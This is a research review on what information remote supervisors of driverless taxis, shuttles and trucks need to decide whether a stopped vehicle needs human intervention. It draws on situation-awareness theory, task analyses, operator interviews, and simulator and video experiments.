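# What remote supervisors need to know to decide when an autonomous vehicle needs intervention

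## What does a remote supervisor decide?

Because no one on board a driverless vehicle can take the wheel, companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks keep staff in control rooms, sometimes on another continent. These staff can look through the vehicle's cameras and help when its software cannot handle a situation alone. Their job titles vary, so this report uses "remote supervisor" for anyone who judges, from away from the vehicle, whether it needs human intervention. An intervention is any step by which a human changes what the vehicle would otherwise do, such as approving a manoeuvre, ordering a stop or handing the vehicle to a colleague who can drive it remotely.

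Most of these vehicles are at Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) explains that a Level 4 vehicle handles the whole driving task and should not need a human to take over, but only within its operational design domain. That domain is the conditions for which engineers designed the automated driving system (the hardware and software that drives the vehicle), such as particular streets, weather, speeds and perhaps hours of the day. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

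When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash. The system can often drive on by itself afterwards. If it cannot, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) calls the result a "stranded vehicle".

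The causes are often things a human driver would hardly notice. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a British trial vehicle that stopped for a cloud of exhaust smoke because its system had classified it as a solid object. Other cases require understanding why something is happening. A driver may edge slowly through a crowd that blocks the road, but not through one gathered around a casualty, and software may not tell the two apart. Such problems have continued as deployment has widened. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described how the robotaxi company's vehicles, by then headed for 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they were not prepared to handle. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet for a software update to address problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*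 reports that one of the incidents behind California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving that month involved a vehicle that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

### Roles and terms

Three terms describe what people do for a vehicle remotely. Remote monitoring is watching one or more vehicles without guiding or driving them. Remote assistance is giving a vehicle information or advice while its own system keeps driving. Remote driving is steering, accelerating and braking the vehicle from a distance.

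Sources use these terms differently. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), which drew on a literature review and interviews with 17 developers, researchers and officials, found that companies apply them inconsistently. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that "remote management" covers driving, monitoring and assistance in a United Nations working document, but everything except driving in a research review. Job titles also vary. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US companies in 2026, uses "remote assistance operators", while Aurora (2026), in its reply about its driverless trucks, uses "remote assistance specialists". Motional replied that it does not use remote assistance operators, but described "remote vehicle assistance" agents who approve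 or amend a vehicle's plans. German law uses "technical supervisor" for a role with its own legal duties.

Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing assistance from driving by where the human's input enters the vehicle's software. The human is assisting if the input goes to the stages that interpret the scene or plan a path, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers that move the vehicle. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment the human uses. For example, an assistant could turn a steering wheel just to indicate that the vehicle should go round an object, and the vehicle's system would still do the driving.

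Researchers' disagreement about monitoring is less obvious, but it matters more for the decision to intervene. Hans and Walter treat monitoring as a separate mode in which an observer has only indirect influence on the vehicle. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues describe it as an activity that fills much of a remote operator's day and turns into assistance or driving when a response becomes necessary. Shi and colleagues don't count it as a separate form of remote operation because, they argue, nobody can monitor effectively without a defined objective, which means knowing what to detect, identify or react to. This is a sound objection to a job description that only says "watch the screens", but it leaves open what the objective should be.

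Wolf and colleagues also use "remote intervention" in a narrow sense, for actions such as releasing a vehicle to continue, ordering it to stop or sounding its horn. The broad sense given at the start is more useful here, because the supervisor must first make the same judgement whichever action follows.

### With a request and without one

Sometimes the vehicle sends a request and the supervisor checks it. Motional's reply describes a typical sequence in which a vehicle meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point, recognises that the situation is outside its routine, stops, and sends the control room some context and a proposed plan. The request already identifies the vehicle, its location and the type of difficulty, so the supervisor only has to approve the plan or suggest another path.

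A vehicle may request help when it doesn't need it. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that its system may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. A supervisor who receives a request therefore still has to judge whether the vehicle needs help, though within narrow limits.

On the other route, the vehicle stands still or drives on without requesting help, and the supervisor must notice that something is wrong. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues call this help proactive, as opposed to reactive. Wolf and colleagues prefer reactive help, and some large operators have built their services around it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistance staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Tesla's letter describes operators who watch a queue of help requests and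 connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them to it.

This arrangement depends on the system detecting when it needs help, and a system that has misread the scene may not ask for it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which vehicles drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and attributes them to failures of perception. If the system doesn't request help in such a case, someone else has to notice the problem, whether a supervisor, a passenger or a police officer at the roadside.

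Supervisors need more information when a vehicle has not requested help, and field trials suggest how much longer it takes to absorb. Mutzenich and colleagues cite trials by Scholtz and colleagues with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds on average when it could not specify the cause. These figures will not carry over to taxis in city traffic. They also understate the difficulty of working without a request, because the operators in both conditions knew that a vehicle needed help. A supervisor who receives no request must first distinguish an abnormal stop from the many normal ones, and a view of the road is seldom enough to do this. It helps to know what the vehicle was about to do, how long it has been stopped, and whether its system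 has detected whatever is in the way.

### Four outcomes

A remote supervisor decides whether to intervene when a vehicle may or may not need help. All four combinations of need and intervention can occur when a vehicle is stopped at a green light.

| | The vehicle needs help | The vehicle would resolve the situation itself |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor intervenes** | Needed intervention: the system has not registered the green light, and the supervisor gets the vehicle moving. | Unneeded intervention: the vehicle is waiting for a queue beyond the junction to clear, and the supervisor calls in a remote driver. |
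| **The supervisor holds back** | Missed intervention: the vehicle stands through several green phases while traffic builds up behind it. | Rightly withheld intervention: the supervisor waits, and the vehicle drives off when the queue clears. |

A vehicle that needs help and one that doesn't may look much the same on the forward camera. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a simulation in which 24 participants watched small fleets of vehicles and passed any that seemed stuck to another operator. Vehicles that stayed put after a light had turned green were among the events meant to prompt an intervention. But the paper's example of an intervention that came too early or was not needed also involves a vehicle at a green light, this one waiting for congestion that the participant cannot see. Both classifications are reasonable, because whether the vehicle needs help depends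 on something the camera doesn't show. Participants also became more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, whether or not it needed help.

A missed intervention usually does more harm to other road users than to the vehicle. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless vehicle in Austin, Texas, that stopped in the roadway in 2026 and obstructed an emergency medical crew on its way to a fatal shooting, until first responders moved it by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of one neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. The vehicles had avoided collisions, which is the purpose of a minimal risk condition, but had created a different hazard. Tandon and colleagues sort these incidents by faults in the vehicle's perception, planning and control. Their list is good evidence of the harm a badly placed stop can cause,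 but it does not measure how often a remote supervisor could have prevented the harm and failed to.

Unneeded interventions take up a supervisor's time and may interrupt a trip that was going well, and some create risks of their own. Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant who marks an area as drivable may lead the system to disregard an object it had detected there, making it less able to avoid a collision. Aurora, Motional and Waymo all state that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. That protection depends on how accurately the system perceives the scene. Shi and colleagues warn that the system cannot reliably avoid collisions outside its operational design domain, and they want continuous human monitoring in such cases.

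The two errors are also connected because a supervisor's time is limited. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to congestion. Waymo responded by giving the vehicles information about outages so that they could cross more decisively. This suggests that many of the requests were unnecessary and that they delayed answers to vehicles that may have needed them.

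Outside a simulator, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether an intervention was needed, because nobody can observe what the vehicle would have done alone. The answer also depends on how much delay is acceptable. A vehicle that would have resolved the problem itself after five minutes did not need help on an empty street, but it did if an ambulance was waiting behind it.

### Three levels of situation awareness

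To avoid both errors, a supervisor needs situation awareness. The usual definition, from Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Mutzenich and colleagues apply this definition to remote work.

At the green light, perception means seeing that the signal has changed and the vehicle has not moved. Comprehension means understanding that the vehicle is waiting to avoid blocking the crossing, because the queue on the far side of the junction is at a standstill. Projection means predicting that the front of the queue is about to move and the vehicle will follow within seconds, so the supervisor does not need to intervene.

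Each level can fail separately. A supervisor who sees the green light and the stationary vehicle, but cannot see the queue, will probably conclude that the system has a fault. Another may understand that the vehicle is in a queue but wrongly predict that the queue will clear soon, when a broken-down lorry will block it for half an hour. The vehicle may need a new route, so a supervisor who waits could miss a necessary intervention.

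The higher levels also take longer to reach. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched videos of a three-lane road. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going relative to their own. A driver in the vehicle builds up this picture during the journey, but remote supervisors who answer requests "drop in", as Mutzenich and colleagues put it, with no memory of the previous minute. Video also gives them weaker depth cues, and they can't feel the vehicle move. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a research review by Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, concludes that remote work differs fundamentally from driving on board, with poorer awareness and less capacity to intervene in time. However, Mutzenich and colleagues note that a vehicle's sensors,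 and data from the rest of the fleet, can give a remote person information that a driver in the vehicle would not have.

### Environment, vehicle and task

Three kinds of information support these judgements. Environment information covers the vehicle's surroundings, such as the signal, the queue, pedestrians, weather and a police officer's gestures. Vehicle information covers the vehicle and its driving system, including speed, position, faults, and the system's detections and their confidence levels. Task information covers the vehicle's goal and progress, such as its route, its next manoeuvre, what it is waiting for and whether passengers are still boarding.

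The queue beyond the junction is thus a fact about the environment, while the driving system's recognition of it is a fact about the vehicle. A supervisor may need both, since the queue is a reason to wait if the system has recognised it and a reason to worry if it has not.

Common definitions of monitoring cover the environment and the vehicle better than the task. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues mention the vehicle's surroundings and data from the vehicle, while Wolf and colleagues list its status, the traffic around it and its interior. Bogg and Birrell's display included some information about all three. A forward video showed the environment, a timer showed how long the vehicle had been standing, a coloured border showed the vehicle's own estimate of risk, and a short text gave the reason for the stop. Even so, participants could not follow the progress of a passenger getting in or out.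 One explained that the longer they went without news, the more they doubted that the stop was deliberate and the more likely a malfunction seemed. Some participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle, or update messages about the passengers' movements.

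## How do researchers find out what information is needed?

A control room could show its staff hundreds of information elements, single items such as a camera view, a timer or the reason for a stop. To find out which of these supervisors need, researchers have interviewed operators and experts, recorded what people notice in driving videos, and broken the work down into steps. Several studies had no experienced supervisors to draw on, which affects their findings.

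### Asking people what they need

Graf's doctoral thesis, *Far Out* (2024), gives the full account of two studies that Graf ran with Heinrich Hussmann. Graf and Hussmann used goal-directed task analysis, a method associated with Endsley that starts from a person's goals and works down to what that person must know.

In the first study, 18 IT professionals from the car industry sat at a driving simulator and imagined that a driverless vehicle needed them to drive it to a safe position. None had controlled such a vehicle remotely, though ten had some experience with drones or similar devices. While the screen was dark, the interviewer asked what they expected to see. The screen then showed a 180-degree view from the driver's position, and participants described what they saw and which functions they wanted. Finally, they drove a route and talked about it afterwards.

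After removing duplicates, Graf and Hussmann had 80 requirements, including tyre pressure and the predicted weather. They sorted these into 12 categories: vehicle position, vehicle status, vehicle issues, vehicle characteristics, vehicle operations, task objectives, on-board sensors, communication state, objects and obstacles, environmental information, weather, and terrain.

The second study, held online in 2020, shortened the list. Ten participants saw a vehicle blocked by an obstacle at a four-way junction, with cars and pedestrians around it. They chose the items they would need to drive it safely, assigned each to a primary or secondary display, and rated each item from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (important). This produced a list of 20 requirements, some whole categories and others single items. The averages below are calculated from Graf's counts of each rating.

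| Requirement | Average rating | Wanted on the primary display |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and obstacles | 4.7 | 10 of 10 |
| 360-degree view | 4.6 | 9 of 10 |
| Status of other sensors | 4.4 | 3 of 10 |
| Vehicle speed | 4.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Data from road infrastructure | 4.2 | 8 of 9 |
| Potential for collision | 4.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Vehicle issues | 4.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Projected vehicle position, allowing for delay | 3.7 | 8 of 10 |
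| Traffic rules | 3.6 | 7 of 10 |
| Projected control actions | 3.5 | 5 of 11 |
| Vehicle position | 3.5 | 5 of 10 |
| Projected paths of other road users | 3.4 | 6 of 9 |
| Charge or fuel level | 3.4 | 2 of 10 |
| Overall vehicle damage | 3.2 | 3 of 10 |
| Terrain features | 3.0 | 5 of 9 |
| Communication state | 2.8 | 1 of 9 |
| Vehicle characteristics, such as size and weight | 2.6 | 3 of 9 |
| Weather | 2.4 | 2 of 9 |
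| Fleet vehicles assigned to the area | 2.0 | 3 of 8 |
| Task objectives | 2.0 | 0 of 10 |

The eleven answers reported from ten participants are presumably a counting error. Graf reports a statistically significant relationship between requirement and rating. But the test divides 193 ratings among 100 cells, and each participant gave about 20 of the ratings, so small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

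Task objectives are at the bottom of the table. Nobody gave them the top rating or wanted them on the primary display. This category mostly covers the operator's own assignments, such as their progress, priority and time limits. The 80 requirements hardly mention the vehicle's purpose. They include its past, current and future actions, but not what it is waiting for or how long it has been stationary.

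This is probably because of the question Graf and Hussmann asked. Their participants had to drive a vehicle that they already knew needed help, so they wanted to see obstacles and avoid hitting them. The list is less useful for a supervisor who is still deciding whether the vehicle needs help.

People who have driven remotely ask for different things from people who haven't. For *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six people who had used a remote driving station for an automated electric truck in north-east England. The interviewees missed the feel of the pedals and steering and the physical feedback from the vehicle, and found the view from three screens somewhat limited. Graf's 80 requirements don't include physical motion, perhaps because people who have never driven remotely don't think to ask for a sensation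 they take for granted in a car.

Experience doesn't settle every question, though. The six said they would keep their eyes on the road even while the truck drove itself. Li and colleagues suggest this was partly because the six had never dealt with such a vehicle and partly because they saw themselves as its safety backup. A company whose staff answer requests from a whole fleet would have to change its service to let them do this.

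Staff on board automated shuttles are a useful comparison for remote supervisors because they can see the road directly. Even so, a workplace analysis by Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024) found that poor system transparency was among the most significant deficits. Seeing the road evidently did not make up for the difficulty of telling what the system was doing.

Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) identified and evaluated information requirements for both remote assistance and remote driving in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*.

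### Recording what people notice

Another approach is to show people a scene and ask what they saw. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking set questions about it. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) objected in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* that set questions limit people's answers to what the researcher thought to ask about. For example, a person may be well aware of the weather but get no credit if nobody asks about it.

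The researchers recruited ten British drivers online and showed them eight silent videos filmed from a moving car, two each from motorways, A roads, rural roads and residential streets. Half of each person's videos included a small rear view. When a video stopped, participants answered two open questions aloud: what is happening, and what will happen next? The researchers split the transcripts, more than 8,000 words, into single items of information and grouped these into themes. Two coders agreed poorly at first, but reached at least 80% agreement on every theme after refining the rules.

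| Question | Theme | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | The road: type, layout, signs, surroundings | 30% |
| | Manoeuvres by the driver and others | 23% |
| | The driver's own position, speed and judgements | 21% |
| | Other vehicles and their drivers | 21% |
| | Pedestrians and other road users | 5% |
| | Precautions against hazards | 1% |
| What will happen next? | The driver's own next actions | 43% |
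| | What other road users will do | 25% |
| | Possible hazards, or their absence | 19% |
| | Changes in the road ahead | 13% |

How often people mention something is a poor measure of how much it matters. More than half of the items about other vehicles were descriptions, such as make, model and colour, while only 3% gave a reason for what another driver was doing. Yet the reason is often what a supervisor needs. In one video the car followed a courier's van, and participants used a descriptive detail, the company's logo, to predict that the van would probably keep stopping. Such inferences can also be wrong, as when one participant who had seen an ambulance expected to come upon an accident and there was none.

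The open questions also captured reports that hazards were absent, which set questions tend to miss. About 15% of the items on hazards recorded that there were none, such as no bends, no pedestrians or a clear road. A test that scores people on the hazards they name would give no credit for these answers, although the absence of hazards may be the right reason to leave a vehicle alone.

Participants differed greatly in what they reported. One said 90% less than another, and a minority did not mention an abandoned refuse truck at the roadside. Mutzenich and colleagues could not fully separate differences in awareness from differences in how much people talk. The choice of videos also affected the results. Pedestrians scored low partly because few appeared, and roadworks are missing because the camera car met none.

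The method has a more basic limitation for studying the decision to intervene, because participants watched only video and imagined themselves driving a car that was having no problems. They could not report noticing a sensor fault or a change of route, because nothing on the screen showed one. The taxonomy is therefore a good inventory of what people learn from watching the road, but it includes almost nothing about what the vehicle should report about itself.

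### Breaking the work into steps

Task analysis starts from the job, and where a similar job already exists, researchers can watch people do it. Bachmann, Briem and colleagues interviewed directors and observed dispatchers in public transport control centres. They found that drivers open contact with one of four call signals: assault, accident, missing replacement, or a wish to talk. The driver has therefore made a first diagnosis before the dispatcher acts. On a driverless bus, the vehicle, a passenger or the dispatcher would have to make that diagnosis.

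Early studies of driverless fleets could not use this kind of observation. Kettwich and Dreßler (2020), in *Requirements of Future Control Centers in Public Transport*, used task analysis to derive requirements for a future workplace where staff would control driverless shuttles. Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, had no control centres or technical supervisors to study, so they combined a literature review with a workshop for developers of vehicles and control-centre displays. This is a reasonable way to plan a new job, but the results reflect how developers expect the work to go.

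Schwindt and colleagues sort the work into monitoring, releasing or deactivating manoeuvres, indirect control, direct control, coordination, communication and other tasks such as documentation. They then divide it between a dispatcher and a teleoperator. The dispatcher monitors the fleet and passes any vehicle that has reached its limits to the teleoperator, who gathers the necessary information, then approves the vehicle's proposed manoeuvre or takes control.

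This division shows that the dispatcher and the teleoperator need different information. The dispatcher has to know which vehicle has a problem and how urgent it is, while the teleoperator has to understand the scene and the proposal. They must also pass information between them, a handover that Schwindt and colleagues describe as relatively unexplored.

*Analyzing the Remote Operation Task to Support Highly Automated Vehicles* (2024) proposes a related method called core task analysis. It starts with the demands of the operating environment, then identifies the resources and skills an operator needs to meet them.

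Operator sequence diagrams also show the order of events. Each person or system has a column, or swim lane, and symbols joined by arrows show who does what and when. In a 2024 study, Parr, Harvey and colleagues used these diagrams for eight situations, with lanes for the computer systems, the passenger, the remote operator and outsiders such as paramedics. Because different analysts tend to draw different diagrams, one analyst made the first drafts, two experts independently drew their own, and the final versions combined all three.

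One diagram covers bad weather. The vehicle drives normally until conditions become too bad for it to operate safely. It then stops in a minimal risk condition and notifies the control centre. The operator either plans a route for the vehicle to follow or, as a last resort, drives it remotely. In both cases, the operator keeps reconsidering whether to continue or change the plan until the computer system determines that conditions are good enough for it to take over again. Passengers should be told when a human becomes involved and when the vehicle resumes driving itself.

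Parr and colleagues state that they have not yet represented the information needed for the choice between planning a route and remote driving. The sequence does, however, make it possible to infer where the needs arise:

- **On receiving the notification**, the operator needs to know where the vehicle has stopped, whether it can safely stay there, and what exactly has defeated the system. Snow on a sensor and a flooded road call for different answers.
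- **Before choosing how to help**, the operator needs to know which sensors still work, what the weather is doing along possible routes, and whether the video link is good enough for remote driving.
- **Before handing back control**, the operator needs the system's assessment of the conditions and some means of checking it.

The eight diagrams contain 83 tasks for remote staff. In 57 of them, the operator performs what Parr and colleagues call remote management, which includes instructing a vehicle that then drives itself and coordinating with other services. In another 23, the operator helps passengers or people outside the vehicle. Only two involve remote driving, which much current research concentrates on. The researchers conclude that future work must focus on assistance and management, although remote driving still needs study. The counts don't reflect how long each task takes or how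 important it is, so they support that conclusion only roughly.

Only one of the 83 tasks is monitoring. Most of the diagrams begin after someone or something has reported a problem, so they show little about how a supervisor would notice a vehicle that has not asked for help. They are also based on the assumption that the passenger does everything the operator asks.

### Is this vehicle stuck or waiting?

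Task analysis can fill that gap if it starts from the decision to intervene. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped behind a delivery van in a narrow street and has not requested help. The supervisor's goal is to get the passenger to the destination without blocking the street or interrupting a vehicle that can handle the situation itself. The supervisor must decide whether to intervene now or wait. Analysts break that decision into smaller questions and identify the information needed to answer each one.

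| Question | Information element | Reason to wait | Reason to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the stop part of the vehicle's plan? | Current manoeuvre and reason for stopping | Giving way to oncoming traffic | No reason, or one that doesn't fit the scene |
| How has the system classified the van? | Label on the detected object | Parked vehicle, to pass | Vehicle in a queue, to follow |
| Will the van move soon? | Forward video sharp enough to show the van's driver | The driver is getting back in | The driver has gone into a building |
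| Can the taxi get past? | Planned path and view of the oncoming lane | A path round the van, with a gap coming | No permitted path, because of a solid line |
| How long can the taxi stay there? | Time standing and rear view | A short stop with nobody behind | An ambulance behind |

No single row is enough to decide whether the taxi needs intervention. If the van's driver has gone indoors, a taxi that has classified the van as parked may still find its own way round, but one that has classified it as queueing traffic may wait until the delivery is over. The two cases look identical on the forward video, so a list based on what people notice in videos would leave out how the taxi has classified the van.

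The same reasoning helps to shorten a list, because an element belongs on it only if a different value could change the decision. The van's colour could not, and on most trips neither could the taxi's charge level, although Graf's participants rated charge well above the bottom quarter of the scale and far above task objectives.

But the result is limited by the analyst's knowledge of how vehicles get stuck. The analyst also assumes that the supervisor will find the label on the van, read it correctly and believe it.

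### What people ask for and what helps them decide

None of these methods measures how often people make the right decision. Interviews record preferences. Someone who asks for one more item in a card-sorting exercise doesn't have to find it among the others while a vehicle blocks a street. Designers have noticed this problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide vehicles past roadworks, reviewed earlier interfaces and the requirements behind them, including Graf and Hussmann's. Its researchers chose a more minimalist design because feedback on one of those interfaces had mentioned overwhelming information.

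People may also not know their own needs well. Mutzenich and colleagues cite Endsley's argument that people cannot be relied on to have insight into their own situation awareness, but reply that remote operators will have to act on the awareness they can consciously reach, so it makes sense to ask about it. These points can both hold, because a supervisor may report accurately which item prompted a decision and still be wrong about whether it improved the decision. For example, one participant in their study said the rear view led to fuller descriptions and another barely looked at it, while the transcripts showed no clear effect.

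In a later thesis, Mutzenich (2022) examined whether certain kinds of additional information can improve situation awareness. Situation awareness is more closely related to the decision to intervene than a stated preference is, though a supervisor can understand a scene well and still intervene too soon.

Bogg and Birrell's fleet-monitoring simulation shows the gap more directly. Many participants praised the stop timer for helping them decide, yet participants tended strongly to intervene in longer stops, whether or not intervention was needed (r = 0.83). The timer may have encouraged them to intervene too early, or they may have grown impatient with a motionless picture. Bogg and Birrell call the timer essential, but it was always on screen, so the experiment cannot show whether it improved decisions.

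The researchers did test another element by removing it. The border of a vehicle's video normally turned amber after the vehicle had stopped for ten seconds. The researchers expected participants to miss more vehicles in need of help without this alert, but participants intervened more often without it, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not. The alert therefore reduced needed interventions as well as unneeded ones, a trade-off that is hard to discover by asking people whether they would like an alert.

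Even this result should be interpreted cautiously, because the stops without an alert always came at the end of a trial. By then, participants had learned to expect an alert and may have taken its absence for a fault. A display that had never used amber might have led to different decisions.

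## What must the supervisor see and hear of the road?

A supervisor deciding whether the taxi behind the delivery van needed intervention had to see whether the van's driver was coming back, whether the oncoming lane was clear and whether an ambulance was waiting behind the taxi. Most of this information about the environment reaches a control room as video, and each kind supports different judgements.

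| Information | What the supervisor judges from it |
|---|---|
| Road layout | Whether there is a way past or round, and what the stopped vehicle is blocking |
| Signs, signals and markings | What the vehicle may do, and whether a sign applies to its road at all |
| Other road users | Where they will go next, and whether they are waiting for the vehicle to move |
| Obstacles | Whether an object is solid, whether it will move, and whether the vehicle could pass it |
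| Weather and light | Whether conditions still suit the driving system, and how far to trust the picture |
| Sound outside | Whether a siren, horn or shout means that the vehicle should move or stay put |

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) lists what remote drivers should know. It starts with requirements for ground robots, such as the location of objects, the weather and the terrain, and adds those for public roads: the country's traffic rules, the meaning of signs, the state of the traffic lights, the speed limit, and whether the car is overtaking or being overtaken. The supervisor of a stopped taxi can do without some of this, since the speed limit rarely affects whether the taxi needs help. Local traffic rules, which cameras can't show, matter more, especially if the control room is on another continent.

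A supervisor needs a view of the road, not just a list of what the vehicle has detected. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a British project from 2018 in which the chance of detecting some road signs was below 80%, mainly because of their position or angle, or because plants or street furniture hid them. Detection has probably improved since then. A vehicle may also follow a sign that applies to a parallel road. A supervisor can discover a missed or misapplied sign only by comparing the vehicle's interpretation with a picture of the sign.

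### What disappears between street and screen

**Field of view.** Unlike a driver on board, who can look in any direction, a remote supervisor sees only what the cameras cover. Linkov and Vanžura warn of blind spots between cameras, which could hide a cyclist beside a vehicle that is about to pull out. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) cites early field trials in which operators first responded to a problem by looking around with the cameras, although the automatic panning took 18 seconds each time.

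Movable cameras can also cause errors. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a 2002 robot rescue contest in which an operator turned the robot's camera to examine something and forgot to turn it back. The camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, but the operator believed it was facing forward and drove the robot into the crowd. A supervisor of a stopped vehicle could similarly mistake a clear side street for the road ahead.

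**Depth.** As people move, they see nearby objects shift more than distant ones, which helps them judge distance. A forward camera gives less of this cue, and poor image quality weakens other cues to distance, so it is harder for a supervisor to tell how far away an obstacle is and whether a gap is wide enough.

**Motion.** Linkov and Vanžura point out that remote drivers cannot feel the car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load. When Mutzenich asked people open questions about driving videos, some participants misjudged the car's speed. A speed reading solves this for the supervised vehicle, but not for an approaching car whose speed determines whether there is time to pull out. A supervisor also would not feel a light collision, which anyone on board would probably notice.

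Hearing the engine can help a supervisor notice a fault, and hearing a siren can alert them to an ambulance that no camera shows yet. Any sound that reaches the control room has lost quality and must be heard over the noise of the room. Its direction matters too. Mutzenich cites an experiment by Ho and Spence in which people in a simulated driving task reacted faster to a car approaching from behind when they heard a horn behind them than when they heard it in front. With a single microphone, a supervisor might therefore know that an emergency vehicle is near but not which way to look. Tandon and colleagues mention remote-driving services that provide a headset for outside sounds along with a 360-degree camera view.

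**Image quality.** Streaming from four high-definition cameras takes at least 50 megabits per second, according to Mutzenich and colleagues, and tunnels and overhanging trees can interrupt the mobile network. They describe a 2020 experiment by Georg and colleagues in which people judged more accurately whether a vehicle could safely continue when the video quality was higher. Using a headset instead of a monitor made no significant difference. Lighting can degrade the image even when the stream is good, so cameras must adjust quickly when a vehicle leaves a tunnel or car park.

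### How long does it take to understand a scene?

The time a person needs depends on what they have to find out. Research on drivers, cited by Mutzenich and colleagues, found that people took around 8 seconds to become aware of hidden or developing hazards and, in a simulator, around 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over driving.

Mutzenich studied a task closer to remote assistance. The researchers used a 360-degree camera on the roof of a stopped car to film problems such as roadworks, closed gates, dead ends and objects in the road. Participants imagined that an automated vehicle had stopped there and chose whether it should continue, go left, go right or reverse. Fifty-two drivers took part, and 47 provided usable data on their decisions.

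Each participant was due to see 60 silent scenes, half in a headset, where they turned their head to look around, and half on a 27-inch monitor, where they dragged the picture with a mouse. The researchers also tracked eye movements and got usable data from 43 people.

| | Headset | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time | 4.65 seconds | 5.81 seconds |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision | 96% | 92% |
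| Viewing time spent on the quarter of the scene ahead | 84% | 67% |
| Viewing time spent on the quarter behind | 2.5% | 4.9% |

People using the headset decided faster and made about half as many errors, although they spent less time looking to the sides and behind. We cannot tell from the experiment which feature of the headset helped. The headset filled about 90 degrees of the wearer's horizontal field of vision, while the monitor filled about 60, and turning one's head is easier than dragging a picture. A wider monitor might provide some of the same benefit.

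The headset also caused significantly more discomfort, though not significantly more eye strain, headache, fatigue or dizziness. Mutzenich recommends it for short periods. Short periods of use could suit a supervisor who handles one request at a time, but a supervisor who must also monitor other vehicles would lose sight of them while wearing the headset.

People took about 26% longer to decide at closed gates, and about 16% longer at dead ends, than at roadworks where a worker signalled the way by hand. They took about 22% less time than at the roadworks when there were objects in the road. The 16% and 22% figures are calculated from the coefficients of Mutzenich's statistical model. On the monitor, decisions to reverse took about 49% longer than decisions to continue. Mutzenich suggests that people may have had to rule out the other three options first.

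Five or six seconds is probably near the minimum for a real request. The researchers dropped 22 of their 90 scenes because the right answer was open to dispute, and a vehicle might refer just such cases to a human. They also told participants to answer as soon as they knew what to do, because the vehicle would carry out the instruction once it was safe, so nobody had to judge the speed of an approaching car or wait for a gap.

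Participants also knew that every vehicle had stopped and needed an instruction. They could choose "continue", but they could not leave the vehicle to resolve the situation itself. The times therefore measure how long participants took to choose how to help after a request, and are little evidence of how quickly a supervisor would notice that a vehicle was in trouble.

### When does an extra view help?

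Mutzenich expected people to understand a scene best when they had both a rear view and sound. In an online experiment, participants watched 16 videos from a moving car. Four videos had both a rear view and sound, four had only the rear view, four had only sound, and four had neither. After each video, participants answered three questions about what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next, and rated their confidence in each answer. The analysis included 94 participants.

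Participants answered only about half the questions correctly. They scored lower with the rear view than without it, and sound had no significant effect. The result was the same when the researchers counted only correct answers given with high confidence.

The choice of questions explains much of this result. So that the four versions were comparable, no question concerned anything that only the rear view showed or that participants could only hear. The rear view could therefore distract people but not help them answer, and it covered a corner of the forward picture. A question about an ambulance behind the car might have reversed the result. The sound came from a camera on the bonnet that picked up wind noise. Scores were higher with sound for the video that included a car horn, but this is weak evidence because there was only one such video.

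The experiment does show that an extra view is a disadvantage when it contains nothing relevant. This is compatible with research cited by Linkov and Vanžura in which operators with more cameras recognised objects from further away. A designer could keep the rear view small while the vehicle moves normally and enlarge it when the vehicle stops in a lane or something approaches from behind, though Mutzenich did not test this.

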